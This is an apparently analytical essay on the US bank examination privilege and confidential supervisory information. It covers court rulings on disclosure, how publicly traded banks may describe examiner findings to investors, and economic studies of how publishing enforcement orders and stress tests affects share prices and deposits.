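A New York judge, Jack Weinstein, listed five factors for this decision in a 1979 case about the failed Franklin National Bank. The D.C. Circuit adopted them in the Fleet case as the minimum that a court must consider:

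- how relevant the evidence is
- whether other evidence is available
- how serious the litigation and its issues are
- what role the government plays in the case
- whether disclosure might make government employees more timid in future

Presnell on Privileges' *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (III)* (2022) describes how a Delaware federal court applied the factors in a 2016 ruling. The Federal Reserve had criticised Wilmington Trust's risk management in 2007 and 2008 and later made it sign a memorandum of understanding, an agreement to correct its problems. The company eventually sold itself for half its stock value. Investors sued it and others, including its auditor KPMG, over statements about its property lending and accounting. The investors asked the Federal Reserve, the OCC and Delaware's banking regulator for examination documents, and all three refused. When they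 asked the court to compel production, the regulators joined the case to assert the privilege.

Suppose Alder Creek's database manager told examiners that the bank was ignoring federal data-security rules, and the bank fired her. She sues in federal court under a law that protects bank employees who report violations to regulators. The bank says it fired her for neglecting the database. She wants the report of examination because she believes the examiners blamed her superiors in it.

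| Factor | Wilmington Trust | Alder Creek |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Favoured disclosure: the reports bore on what the bank knew | Favours disclosure: the report may show whom the examiners held responsible |
| Other evidence | Favoured disclosure: the bank's own records were no substitute | Unclear: emails and testimony may show why she lost her job |
| Seriousness | Favoured disclosure: a bank had failed, and confidence in markets was at stake | Unclear: the case concerns one job, but also people's freedom to talk to examiners |
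| Government's role | Favoured secrecy: the regulators were not parties, and nobody accused them of misconduct | Favours secrecy, for the same reasons |
| Future timidity | Favoured disclosure: the bank had already failed | Mostly favours secrecy: the examiners still have to deal with the same managers |

The Delaware judge read the documents privately and agreed that the privilege covered most of them, but ordered the regulators to produce nearly everything. The main exception was a summary that only repeated the reports. The judge also warned that the finding on timidity should have "no precedential value", because each court has to weigh the factors for itself.

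Alder Creek's case is harder to decide. An examiner who expects her criticism of a manager to be used in court may soften it. But employees will also tell examiners less if banks can fire them for talking and they can't get the evidence to prove it. A judge would probably order the bank to produce the pages about the database, with the rest blacked out, and limit who could read them. The D.C. Circuit advised judges to consider both precautions whenever they override the privilege.

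The first two factors tend to favor the same side. In a 1993 case, the D.C. Circuit observed that an examination report can be such an objective record of events, made at the time, that "no satisfactory substitute" exists. This is often true, so a litigant who proves that the report is highly relevant has usually also done much to prove that no other evidence will do. The agency then has to rely on the other three factors, and the last is hard to argue if the bank has failed.

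Courts have overridden the privilege in other cases. In 2013 a New York federal judge ordered Bank of China to produce material it had shared with the OCC, ruling that the public interest outweighed any privilege, according to a note on Mondaq. Mealey's *11th Circuit Upholds Decision To Override Bank Examination Privilege* reports that an appeals court upheld an override in a case involving two former bank directors. Because courts sometimes override the privilege, a bank should not promise anyone that its examination findings will stay out of court. A few cases can't establish how often this happens, since many disputes never produce a published ruling.

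### When the government's motives are at issue

The five factors rest on the assumption that the agency is not involved in the underlying dispute. *In re Subpoena Duces Tecum Served on the Office of the Comptroller* (1998), which arose from the collapse of the Bank of New England, required the D.C. Circuit to decide what happens when the agency is involved.

Between 1989 and January 1991, the bank's parent company transferred millions of dollars in assets to the bank to keep it going. On 6 January 1991 the OCC declared the bank insolvent, and the parent filed for bankruptcy the next day. The parent's bankruptcy trustee sued the FDIC to undo the transfers. He alleged that the FDIC, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had known that both companies were insolvent, and had pressed the parent to move its assets into the bank so that the FDIC would lose less when it failed. He had some evidence, because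 the Comptroller had told Congress that the transfers may have reduced the FDIC's losses.

The trustee needed to show what the regulators had intended, so he subpoenaed their internal documents. The regulators handed over some and withheld others under the deliberative process privilege, which protects internal discussions throughout the government. A trial judge in Washington applied the five factors and sided with the regulators. The judge thought the case was not serious because nothing showed that the OCC or the Federal Reserve had engaged in misconduct.

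The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision without weighing the factors. It held that the government cannot invoke the privilege when a claim depends on the government's intent. Otherwise, the trustee would have to prove the officials' intent without seeing what they wrote.

The government asked the court to reconsider because it feared that anyone who challenged a federal decision as arbitrary could now demand the agency's internal papers by alleging a bad motive. In its October 1998 opinion on rehearing, the court replied that judges in such cases look at an agency's stated reasons, so officials' private motives are normally irrelevant. The court limited its ruling to claims "directed at the agency's subjective motivation".

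The ruling is about the deliberative process privilege, but the court called the bank examination privilege its "close cousin", and the same logic should apply to both. The ruling would not help a bank that merely thinks its rating is unreasonable, but a bank might be able to obtain examiners' internal emails if its legal claim required proof that they had acted from an unlawful motive.

### State law and the failed 1999 bill

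The privilege also may not apply in some kinds of lawsuit. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal courts apply judge-made federal privileges to claims under federal law. In diversity cases, which are state-law claims between people from different states, they apply state privilege law instead.

States differ widely on whether litigants can obtain examination findings. Epstein contrasts Delaware, where a statute bars litigants from obtaining confidential supervisory information in any civil action, with Michigan, whose supreme court has held that a secrecy law does not stop state officers from testifying about examinations. Washington State lets a court release the relevant parts of a report if the litigant can't get them elsewhere.

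Epstein argues that the results make little sense. In *SBAV v. Porter Bancorp*, a diversity case, a plaintiff wanted examination records from the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. The federal court in Kentucky held in 2015 that Kentucky law applied and did not protect the records, even though both regulators are federal. In *Fisher v. Ocwen Loan Servicing*, a fraud case under federal law, a plaintiff in Texas wanted examination records from West Virginia's regulator. West Virginia law would have kept the records secret, but the court applied the weaker federal privilege and then overrode it for good cause.

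The Kentucky example is weaker than it looks, because the parties settled while the regulators were asking the court to reconsider, and the court later vacated its decision. But Epstein's main point holds. When a manager speaks frankly to a Federal Reserve examiner, neither can know whether a future lawsuit will involve federal or state claims, and therefore which rule will protect what they say. If frankness depended on a reliable promise of secrecy, as the argument from candour assumes, these gaps in the privilege should already have damaged supervision. Perhaps they have, or perhaps bankers worry less about lawsuits than the courts assume.

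Congress has twice passed up the chance to write the privilege into law. In 1972 the Supreme Court proposed a rule of evidence protecting official information that FOIA exempts from disclosure, which would have included examination reports. Congress declined to adopt a list of specific privileges and left the subject to judges. In 1999 Bill McCollum, a Florida congressman who said that banks were hesitating to be candid with regulators, introduced the Bank Examination Report Protection Act. The bill would have made CSI the agency's property and privileged from disclosure, and would have given state examinations the same protection in federal litigation. Litigants would have had to ask the regulator for reports instead of the bank, and in most cases a court could have done little more than confirm that the documents were CSI.

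Federal and state regulators supported the idea, but the bill died in committee, and Epstein found no clear explanation in the legislative record. The bill would have solved the problem of conflicting state laws, but it would also have removed most of the good-cause exception, so the Wilmington Trust investors would probably never have seen the reports. Congress could fix the conflict without removing the exception by applying the existing privilege, with its five factors, to federal examination records in every civil case.

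Epstein suggests that judges could do something similar without Congress, because federal common law sometimes overrides state law where "uniquely federal interests" are at stake, and he argues that effective bank supervision is one. But courts would have to depart from a literal reading of Rule 501, so a statute would be safer.

The 2026 proposals cannot create a privilege, because no statute lets the agencies do so by regulation. They deal with procedure. The OCC would define a "demand" for its information to include any written request, such as one from a state banking regulator, as well as subpoenas and court orders. The FDIC says its proposal would simplify its rules on disclosure in litigation.

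## What a bank may tell its investors

A publicly traded bank has to report regularly on its business, and securities law forbids it to mislead investors. Investors would often like to know when examiners have given the bank a poor rating or told it to correct something. The Federal Reserve's rule in the eCFR has no exception for the investing public, so the bank needs permission from the Fed's General Counsel to tell them. The OCC's and FDIC's 2026 proposals would do little to change this, because they mostly widen sharing with chosen recipients who sign confidentiality agreements, and a publicly traded company has to inform the whole market at once.

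### Silence and half-truths

Securities law does not require a company to publish everything investors would like to know, which narrows its conflict with supervisory confidentiality. The US Supreme Court considered such an omission in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would cap the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%.

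Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. Moab argued that Macquarie had broken a separate rule, Item 303, which requires companies to report known trends likely to have a material effect on their income. It claimed that this failure to report was enough to support a fraud claim.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits lies and also prohibits leaving out facts that investors need in order not to be misled by "statements made". An investor therefore has to identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. The Court held that a "pure omission", in which the company says nothing on the subject, does not violate the rule, unlike a half-truth, which is accurate as far as it goes but omits a critical qualification.

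Suppose Alder Creek, the hypothetical bank whose examiners criticised its customer database, has listed shares. If its annual report doesn't mention database security or the bank's examinations, that is a pure omission. If the report says that Alder Creek "maintains a constructive relationship with its examiners, who recognise the strength of its controls", that is at best a half-truth. Most companies could correct a half-truth by adding the missing fact, but Alder Creek can't disclose the examiners' criticism because it is CSI, so it has to avoid making the misleading statement in the first place.

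Even after *Macquarie*, a bank can face legal action for staying silent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still enforce Item 303, and investors can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act if a registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities to the public, leaves out a fact that the law requires. A bank raising new capital therefore takes a bigger risk by staying silent than one that is only publishing its annual report.

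*The Supreme Court's Macquarie Infrastructure Decision*, by Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, warns that the ruling could encourage companies to stay silent about troubling topics. Investors might then have to rely on analysts' pointed questions to draw out a statement. A bank's safest answer to a question about its examinations is that it never discusses them. It has to give that answer even in years when the examinations go well, because otherwise analysts will take a refusal to answer as a sign of bad results.

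### Describing the weakness without the examiner

The SEC's disclosure rules mostly ask about a company's business, not about what a regulator thinks of it. Item 303 covers trends, and Item 105 covers the main factors that make an investment risky. A bank's lawyers can therefore often satisfy both sets of rules by disclosing what is wrong and what it will cost, without revealing that an examiner raised it. Alder Creek could write:

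> We have identified weaknesses in how we control access to our customer database and expect to spend about $12 million correcting them by the end of next year.

It could not write:

> Federal Reserve examiners have criticised our controls over our customer database and told us to correct them by the end of next year.

An investor learns more about Alder Creek's finances from the first sentence because it gives the cost. The second discloses a supervisory finding. Alder Creek can safely publish the first because it can base it on the outside audit that found the same weakness before the examination. If the bank had learned of the weakness only from the examiners, the sentence would be derived from CSI, and the bank would do better to run its own tests first and describe the results.

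This approach works less well if the weakness holds up an acquisition. Alder Creek can announce that it has halted its purchase of another bank while it repairs the database. But the purchase may depend on when the Federal Reserve is satisfied, which could be long after the engineers finish. An investor who hears only about the repairs may expect the deal to close sooner than the bank does. Alder Creek should either give no date or ask the General Counsel for permission to explain the delay.

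Warnings about risks need similar care. "Regulators could find fault with our controls" is a fair warning from a bank with a clean record. Once examiners have found fault, the same words describe something that has already happened as if it were only a possibility.

### Why a bank may not advertise a good rating

A bank with a CAMELS rating of 1, the best possible, might want to publicize it. In 2005 the banking agencies learned that some insurers were asking for the ratings, and in some cases requiring them, before selling banks directors' and officers' liability insurance, which covers lawsuits against a company's managers. In the *Interagency Advisory on the Confidentiality of the Supervisory Rating* (2005), the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS (a supervisor of savings associations that Congress has since abolished) reminded banks that they could not disclose a rating to insurers or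 other unrelated outsiders without permission. The agencies also asked the association of state insurance commissioners to help stop insurers from requesting the ratings.

The ban covers more than the rating itself. Under the advisory, a bank may not make "any representations concerning the report or the report's findings" without written permission. A bank could not advertise "top marks from federal examiners" or hint to an insurer that its rating was good. Banks were instead to refer insurers to public sources, such as call reports, securities filings, private credit ratings and published enforcement orders. They could also share their own reports on their performance or internal affairs, if these contained nothing that the rules prohibit. The Federal Reserve still listed an interagency advisory on the subject among its policy letters in April 2026.

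The advisory relies on the legal prohibition and does not explain why good news should be secret. The best reason is that if banks could disclose good ratings, the bad ones would soon become apparent. If banks rated 1 could advertise, customers would assume that every other bank had a 2 or worse. Banks rated 2 would then advertise so that nobody took them for a 3, and eventually only the weakest banks would be silent. The secrecy hurts well-run banks, which cannot use their best evidence to negotiate a cheaper insurance policy. The public sources are only a partial substitute, because they show an insurer a bank's finances but not what examiners think of its managers, whom the policy covers.

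### The M&T lawsuit

In *Jaroslawicz v. M&T Bank Corporation* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Delaware gave the clearest recent ruling on whether CSI rules protect a bank from its shareholders. M&T agreed in August 2012 to buy Hudson City Bancorp, which was struggling after the financial crisis. In a joint proxy statement that took effect on 22 February 2013, the two banks asked their shareholders to approve the merger and warned that the required regulatory approval might come late or not at all.

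On 12 April, six days before Hudson City's shareholders voted, the banks announced that the Federal Reserve had "identified certain regulatory concerns" with M&T's controls against money laundering. They said the merger would take substantially longer than expected. The shareholders still approved the merger overwhelmingly, and the Federal Reserve approved it in September 2015.

Hudson City shareholders sued M&T and Hudson City under section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which forbids companies to mislead shareholders when asking for their votes. They said the February statement offered only boilerplate about regulatory risk when M&T already knew of specific problems. The trial court dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived part of it in 2020.

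That ruling worried securities lawyers. McLoughlin and Bloomfield (2021), in *3rd Circuit panel raises the bar on risk disclosures*, wrote that it had been "an article of faith" that a company need not disclose a government investigation unless silence would make one of its statements misleading, and they thought the Third Circuit had called this into question. But the court had only assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage.

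In March 2026 Judge Evan Wallach ruled for the banks without a trial. He accepted the CSI defence and held that M&T would have violated federal regulations and the bank examination privilege if it had published its regulators' opinions and recommendations. The shareholders had argued that the privilege belongs to regulators and applies only when someone demands documents in litigation. Wallach thought the regulators' ownership of the privilege weakened the shareholders' case, because a bank has no right to publish a secret that belongs to its regulator.

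The shareholders also argued that M&T's own business documents were not CSI, and that they wanted only a short, plain account of the regulatory review. Wallach replied mainly that they had not shown how M&T could lawfully have given one. M&T's expert had said that confidentiality would strictly limit what the bank could disclose, and the shareholders offered no expert to contradict him. The public version of the opinion has gaps where Wallach describes what the Federal Reserve had told M&T.

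Banks will cite this ruling often, but it protects them less than it seems to. Wallach treated the privilege and the CSI regulations as nearly the same, although the privilege does not cover purely factual material. Better-prepared plaintiffs could propose a sentence like Alder Creek's, which describes weak controls and their cost without mentioning an examiner. They could also ask why the bank did not seek permission to say more. M&T's April announcement referred to a supervisory concern, so the Federal Reserve had presumably agreed to it.

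Wallach had other reasons to rule for the banks. He found no evidence that M&T knew in February that its compliance problems would delay the merger substantially, and he thought the April announcement had told shareholders what they needed to know before they voted. He also found that the shareholders had failed to prove that the alleged omissions caused their losses. A court that disagreed with him about CSI could therefore have reached the same result.

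### The Citigroup lawsuit

Secrecy can also protect a bank by keeping investors from learning the facts they need for a complaint. In October 2020 the OCC and the Federal Reserve criticised Citigroup's risk management in published consent orders, and the bank paid a $400 million fine. Investors sued over about 60 statements that Citigroup and its executives had made since January 2016. In one, Michael Corbat, then chief executive, said Citigroup had made "the necessary investments" in compliance, risk and control.

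Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the investors' complaint in *In re Citigroup Securities Litigation* (Preska, 2023). She found most of the statements about risk management too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Citigroup had also warned repeatedly that regulators were examining it and might find its policies inadequate. The 2020 orders referred to longstanding problems, but they did not show what Citigroup knew when it made each statement. Preska noted that the investors never identified what the examination reports contained, or even a year in which regulators had raised a particular concern. In November 2025 a judge refused to revive the case because the investors' revised complaint still alleged too little, according to *Citi Investors Can't Have New Shot At Suit Over $400M Fine* (Hill, 2025).

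The investors could hardly have supplied those details. The CSI rules kept the reports secret, and plaintiffs in securities class actions generally can't get documents through discovery until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Preska applied the ordinary standard for fraud complaints, but that standard is much harder to meet when the best evidence is confidential by law.

At a 2017 investor conference, Corbat invited people to judge Citigroup's risk management by "the dogs that haven't barked". The absence of public trouble was poor evidence, because a bank's regulators usually say nothing in public until they issue a formal order.

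Silicon Valley Bank's investors filed an amended complaint in January 2024, after the Federal Reserve had published much of the failed bank's supervisory record. The complaint survived every motion to dismiss in June 2025, according to *In re SVB Financial Group Securities Litigation*, a case page by the investors' lawyers, BLB&G.

### What investors would do with the information

Critics of the ban say it makes investors price banks without knowing what examiners have found. Guerrera (2011), in *Citi under fire over disclosure*, reported on newly released documents showing that the OCC had written to Citigroup on 14 February 2008 with concerns about how it valued mortgage-backed securities. An analyst and several accounting experts attacked the bank for not disclosing the criticism. Anyone who bought Citigroup shares that spring relied on valuations that a regulator with access to its books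 had questioned. If investors can't tell which banks worry examiners, they will pay too much for weak banks and too little for sound ones, and prices will correct suddenly when the trouble becomes public.

Defenders of the ban reply that investors would treat every criticism as a forecast of failure. Examiners find faults even at healthy banks, and Preska described a system in which regulators communicate "multifarious inadequacies" to large banks. An investor who saw only one bank's criticisms would have nothing to compare them with and might sell. Shareholders can't start a run by selling, but a falling share price can frighten depositors into withdrawing their money.

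M&T's experience gives some support to each side. The Federal Reserve's concerns delayed the merger by more than two years, but the Fed approved the deal while M&T was still correcting the problems, which took until July 2017. Even serious criticism did not mean the bank was about to fail. Investors also seem to have coped with the news. Both banks' share prices reacted on the day of the April announcement, but Hudson City's shareholders still voted for the merger. However, this is only one case, and a weaker bank's depositors might have been less calm.

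The 2008 letter is a harder case for defenders of the ban, because it concerned figures that Citigroup was publishing. Alder Creek can describe its database problem without mentioning an examiner because it agrees that the problem exists. A bank that thinks its valuations are right sees no weakness to report, so investors won't learn that its regulator disagrees. The Federal Reserve could promise to decide within a few days whenever a bank asks to disclose a criticism in a securities filing. This would allow for such cases without making whole examination reports public.

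## When the regulator publishes, and what publication does

A bank may not publish its own examination findings, but its regulator may, and by law must publish some of them. Economists have studied what happened to share prices and deposits after publication. Their work is the best evidence on whether disclosure would cause runs or make bankers less frank with examiners, as defenders of secrecy say.

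### What regulators already publish

| Publication | Basis | What it tells outsiders about a named bank |
|---|---|---|
| Final enforcement orders | 12 U.S.C. 1818(u) | What the agency thinks is wrong, and what the bank must do |
| Community-lending evaluations | 12 U.S.C. 2906 | A grade for how well the bank serves its local area, including poorer neighbourhoods |
| Stress test results | Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | How much a large bank would lose in an imagined severe recession |
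| Reviews after a failure | The agency's choice, or an inspector general's duty if the failure was costly | What examiners had found before the bank failed |

Regulators used to keep enforcement orders secret. In 1985, after the collapse of a large Chicago bank, Continental Illinois, the FDIC proposed to publish them. Banks warned of runs, and only 57 of the 768 letters the FDIC received supported the idea, according to *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019). The proposal stalled, but in August 1989, during a wave of bank failures, Congress required the agencies to publish every final order. A bank could still avoid publicity by negotiating a "written agreement" instead, until Congress closed that gap in November 1990. The statute lets an agency delay publishing an order if it finds in writing that publication would seriously threaten a bank's safety.

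Stress tests became public in 2009, when the government tested the 19 largest banks during the financial crisis and published projected losses for each. The Federal Reserve disclosed less detail two years later, as the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?* (2014) recounts. The Dodd-Frank Act required regular tests, and in September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted changes meant to make them more transparent.

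The Federal Reserve publishes its ordinary ratings only in aggregate, so depositors at a large bank cannot find out whether the Fed considers it well managed. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Fed considered roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets well managed, a sharp increase from 2024.

### Opening the files after 25 years

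Exemption 8 has no time limit, so an agency can withhold an examination report from 1950 as readily as one from last year. The OCC has proposed a limit for its own records. Under proposed section 4.13(b)(2), it would release records requested under FOIA that it had created or received at least 25 years earlier, unless an exemption applied and there was also good cause to withhold them.

The OCC reasons that most people who took part in such an old examination will have left their jobs and most of the criticisms will no longer apply to the bank, so disclosure would do little to discourage frank conversation today. Disclosure would also help academics and the public understand how the agency supervises banks and hold it to account. The OCC has asked whether it should anonymise or combine the records first, and whether 25 years is the right limit.

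The proposal is cautious. The OCC would release records only on request, and it could find good cause to refuse whenever disclosure "conflicts with the purposes" of its confidentiality rules. One of those purposes is to keep information confidential, so an unwilling official could refuse almost any request. The final rule should list the acceptable reasons for refusal, such as protecting a borrower's personal details, which is the OCC's own example. The period also looks too long for banks that no longer exist, because their records stop being useful to competitors and depositors well before it ends.

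### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. Two days earlier it had announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities and a plan to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March alone.

The Federal Reserve supervised SVB and had rated its management satisfactory for years. Michael Barr, then the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, told Congress that month that examiners had issued six findings in late 2021 about how the bank managed its liquidity, including its plans for raising cash in an emergency. In May 2022, he said, they issued three more, about its board, its risk management and its internal audit. That summer they lowered its management rating to 3, or "fair", which limited its freedom to expand. In November they criticised how it managed the risk of rising interest rates. When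 SVB collapsed it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

Outsiders knew none of this, but they could see much of the underlying problem. SVB had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value as rates rose. Its annual report for 2022 showed that the bonds it meant to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, a gap nearly as large as its shareholders' equity. Its filings also showed that most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. A careful reader could conclude that SVB would be in serious trouble if it had to sell the bonds, but could not know that examiners had doubts about its plans for avoiding such a sale.

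On 28 April 2023 the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review, led by Barr, of SVB's failure, along with ratings and examination documents that it would normally keep confidential. The review blamed SVB's managers and directors for failing to manage its risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found. It partly blamed a change in supervisory policy under Barr's predecessor. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a later report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general was more critical of the supervisory staff and did not blame a less assertive culture under that predecessor. Other readers drew their own conclusions from the examination documents, without which nobody outside the agency could have joined the debate.

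Critics of secrecy think the public should have known earlier. The financial economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt wrote in *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that examiners often delay a downgrade for several quarters because they fear being wrong and expect the bank to challenge them. If ratings were public, investors would notice a late downgrade, and supervisors would have to justify it. Bill Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed publishing supervisors' most urgent criticisms, along with the agreements that a holding company makes when it loses its well-managed status. In a column quoted in *Dudley Pushes Transparency in Bank Regulation* (Future of Capitalism, 2024), he argued that shareholders would flee a bank whose response was not credible. But he also warned that supervisors who had to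 publish at once might hesitate to criticise a bank at all. ABA Banking Journal reported that Thomas Hoenig, when he was vice chairman of the FDIC, wanted large banks to disclose examiners' material findings themselves, with their own explanations.

A defender of secrecy can point to the speed of the run. SVB's depositors were mostly companies with large uninsured balances, and many of them knew each other. If the Federal Reserve had published the downgrade in the summer of 2022, when the bonds SVB held had already lost much of their value, it might have set off the run several months earlier without saving the bank.

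Publishing the liquidity findings in late 2021 would have been much safer, because interest rates had not yet risen and SVB could have sold bonds to repay nervous depositors without a ruinous loss. But publishing the ratings then would have done harm, because they were still satisfactory and would have reassured people. Mehran and Spatt concede that full disclosure of the supervisors' assessments probably would not have saved SVB, because the assessments were inadequate. The case supports publishing specific criticisms early more than publishing ratings.

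### Whether examiners know more than the market

Publication can inform investors only if examiners know something investors don't. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues tested this in *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (2026), using the Federal Reserve's ratings of bank holding companies. They presented the work at the Bank for International Settlements in May 2026.

They first built a model to predict each rating from public information. Six financial ratios explained about 68% of the variation in ratings. A much longer list of figures from the companies' public filings raised this to 70%, and adding market data for publicly traded companies raised it to 71%. The remaining 30% or so reflects what examiners learned privately, along with their own habits and mistakes.

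Several results suggest that the gap between a bank's actual rating and the rating predicted from public figures partly reflects real information that examiners learn inside the bank. If so, the gap should be larger when examiners have better access, and it was. It was about 15% smaller when the bank was more than 50 miles from the Federal Reserve's office, and about 12% smaller when examiners worked off-site. It was also about 20% smaller for publicly traded companies, about which outsiders already know more.

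Ratings also partly reflect the examiner's temperament. An examiner whose past ratings were one grade tougher than the researchers' model predicted tended to be about a quarter of a grade tougher in the next examination, even after the researchers allowed for differences between banks. Ratings were also more lenient before crises and stricter after them, so public ratings would have given depositors the least warning before a crisis, when they most needed it.

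For each grade that a company's rating was tougher than predicted, its assets were about 6% smaller a year later than they would otherwise have been, and it held slightly more capital. Ratings that were more lenient than predicted preceded more bad loans. The ratings had these effects while they were confidential, which somewhat weakens the claim that supervisors need publicity to influence a bank.

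### What happened to share prices

The 1989 law created a natural experiment, because regulators suddenly had to announce that they considered particular banks deeply troubled. In *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis* (1999; revised journal version 2000), Jordan, Peek and Rosengren studied 35 publicly traded holding companies whose banks received formal orders between 1989 and 1994. They compared each company's share price around the first news of the order with the price investors would have expected given the general market.

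The shares fell by an average of 5% over three days, and by about 8% relative to the market over a month. Investors had learned something from the order, but they did not take it to mean that the bank would fail.

The shares fell less when the bank had already reported losses. Shares in the nine companies that had reported losses in three of the previous four quarters fell by about 1.4%, while shares in the four that had reported none fell by 8.4%. These groups are small, but the pattern suggests that publication lowers share prices more for banks that concealed problems than for banks already known to be weak, which is roughly what advocates of disclosure hope for.

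The paper also looked at whether panic spread to other banks. When Bank of Boston became the first in New England to announce a formal order, shares of other banks in the region fell by about 2.6%. They fell by 6% at the one-third of banks with the most commercial property lending, which was the source of much of the region's trouble, and hardly at all at the one-third with the least. Investors were working out which banks had the same problem rather than selling all bank shares in a panic.

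However, the researchers had to leave out some of the weakest companies, including four whose shares had already fallen below $2. The results are therefore weaker evidence about banks on the edge of failure, where a run is most likely.

### What depositors did

The argument that publication could cause a run depends on how depositors react, not shareholders. Jordan and colleagues found that total deposits at the 35 companies fell by an average of 1.7% in the quarter of the announcement. Large time deposits, which customers commit for a fixed period and which often exceed the insurance limit, fell by 10.3%. In *Do depositors care about enforcement actions?*, Gilbert and Vaughan (2000) examined 87 Federal Reserve announcements and compared the banks with similar ones that had no order. They found no unusual withdrawals and no sign that the banks had to pay more to keep deposits.

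Later studies found larger effects. Kleymenova and Tomy compared secret orders issued before the 1989 law with public orders issued after it, using data from 1985 to 1997. Publication reduced total deposits by 3.2% to 7% over the following three years, relative to banks with secret orders. Uninsured deposits were about 25% lower at banks under public orders than at similar banks with no order, but that comparison measures the effect of both the order and its publication.

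The difference matters because a bank under an order often chooses to shrink. Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas (2019) studied orders from 2000 to 2014 and found that total deposits fell by 8.5%, and uninsured deposits by 14.5%, in the year after an order. They attributed most of the decline to banks cutting their assets and therefore needing less money from depositors.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks* (Martin, Puri and Ufier, 2018), which tracks every account daily at an unnamed bank with about $2 billion in assets. About a year before the bank failed, its regulator issued a public cease-and-desist order, which commands a bank to stop an unsafe practice. The local press reported the order within days. Between the order and the failure, uninsured checking and savings accounts were 18 percentage points more likely than insured ones to be emptied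 or nearly emptied, compared with 2.5 points in a calm period in 2006. Many of the uninsured depositors who left also withdrew their insured money.

Yet in its last year the bank replaced about a third of its deposit base by raising its interest rates and advertising them online. Most of the new deposits were just under the insurance limit. Martin and colleagues found a similar shift towards insured deposits at more than 2,000 other banks that faced regulatory action. This helps explain why the earlier studies, which used only quarterly totals, found so little movement.

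Publication can set off a run, but it can also fail to discipline a weak bank. Uninsured depositors withdraw their money after bad news, as advocates of market discipline expect, but the bank can replace them with insured depositors, who have no reason to care about its condition. A bank near failure can then keep operating with money that the FDIC guarantees.

Kleymenova and Tomy found in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility* that deposits leaving a bank under an order mostly went to other banks in the same or nearby counties, and came back in the years after the order ended. Depositors seem to have lost confidence in that bank rather than in the banking system as a whole.

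### How publication changed the regulators

Regulators behaved differently once the 1989 law made their orders public. Kleymenova and Tomy estimated that a bank with given finances was about five times as likely to receive an order after the law as before it. They also found that regulators relied more on figures that outsiders could check. Before the law, a bank with many bad loans was 1.27 times as likely to receive an order as one with few, and this rose to 1.81 times afterwards.

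*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021), a later version of the paper, also found that regulators intervened sooner and that the orders became more complex and full of boilerplate. The changes were stronger in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that publicity contributed to them. Banks under public orders improved their capital and the quality of their loans, but those that failed did so faster.

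The fivefold estimate is probably too high. The 2019 draft identified secret orders from notices that regulators published when they ended an order after August 1989, so it missed orders that ended earlier and orders against banks that failed before their orders ended. Going back only four years reduced this problem but couldn't eliminate it. The savings and loan crisis of the same period gave regulators other reasons to act, though the 2021 version tested for this and reached similar results.

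Supervisors acted more often after 1989, although Dudley feared that publication would make them hesitate. Even a much smaller increase would be a problem for defenders of secrecy. But supervisors had to publish only their final orders and could still raise problems privately first, so we can't infer from the increase what they would do if every criticism were public.

### What stress tests did to prices

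The 2009 stress test found that 10 of the 19 banks needed a combined $75 billion or so of new capital. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino found in 2014 that investors had already largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares of the banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls did worse when the results came out. In a 2017 study of a longer series of tests, Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found that the tested banks' share prices moved more than usual around the announcements and that trading volume rose, so investors were still learning from the results.

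Those results did not start runs, but *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) explains two ways in which a stress test differs from an ordinary examination. The 2009 test was meant to restore confidence, which the government could do only by showing people what it had found. The government also promised to supply any capital that banks could not raise from investors, so depositors who read that their bank had a shortfall also read that the shortfall would be filled. Publishing a CAMELS rating of 4 would not give them that reassurance.

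Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, supported publishing the results but warned of side effects. For example, bank managers may change their business to pass the test rather than to reduce risk, and traders may stop doing their own research. Chicago Booth's *Bank Stress Tests* reports that Goldstein and Sapra advised the Federal Reserve to keep its models secret so that banks could not "study to the test". Heitz and Wheeler considered it an open question whether the disclosures encourage or discourage private research.

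### How good information can make banks less safe

Economists have two main theories of why publishing accurate findings might do harm even if nobody panics. In one, called the Hirshleifer effect, publication stops banks from insuring each other. Jack Hirshleifer described this effect in 1971.

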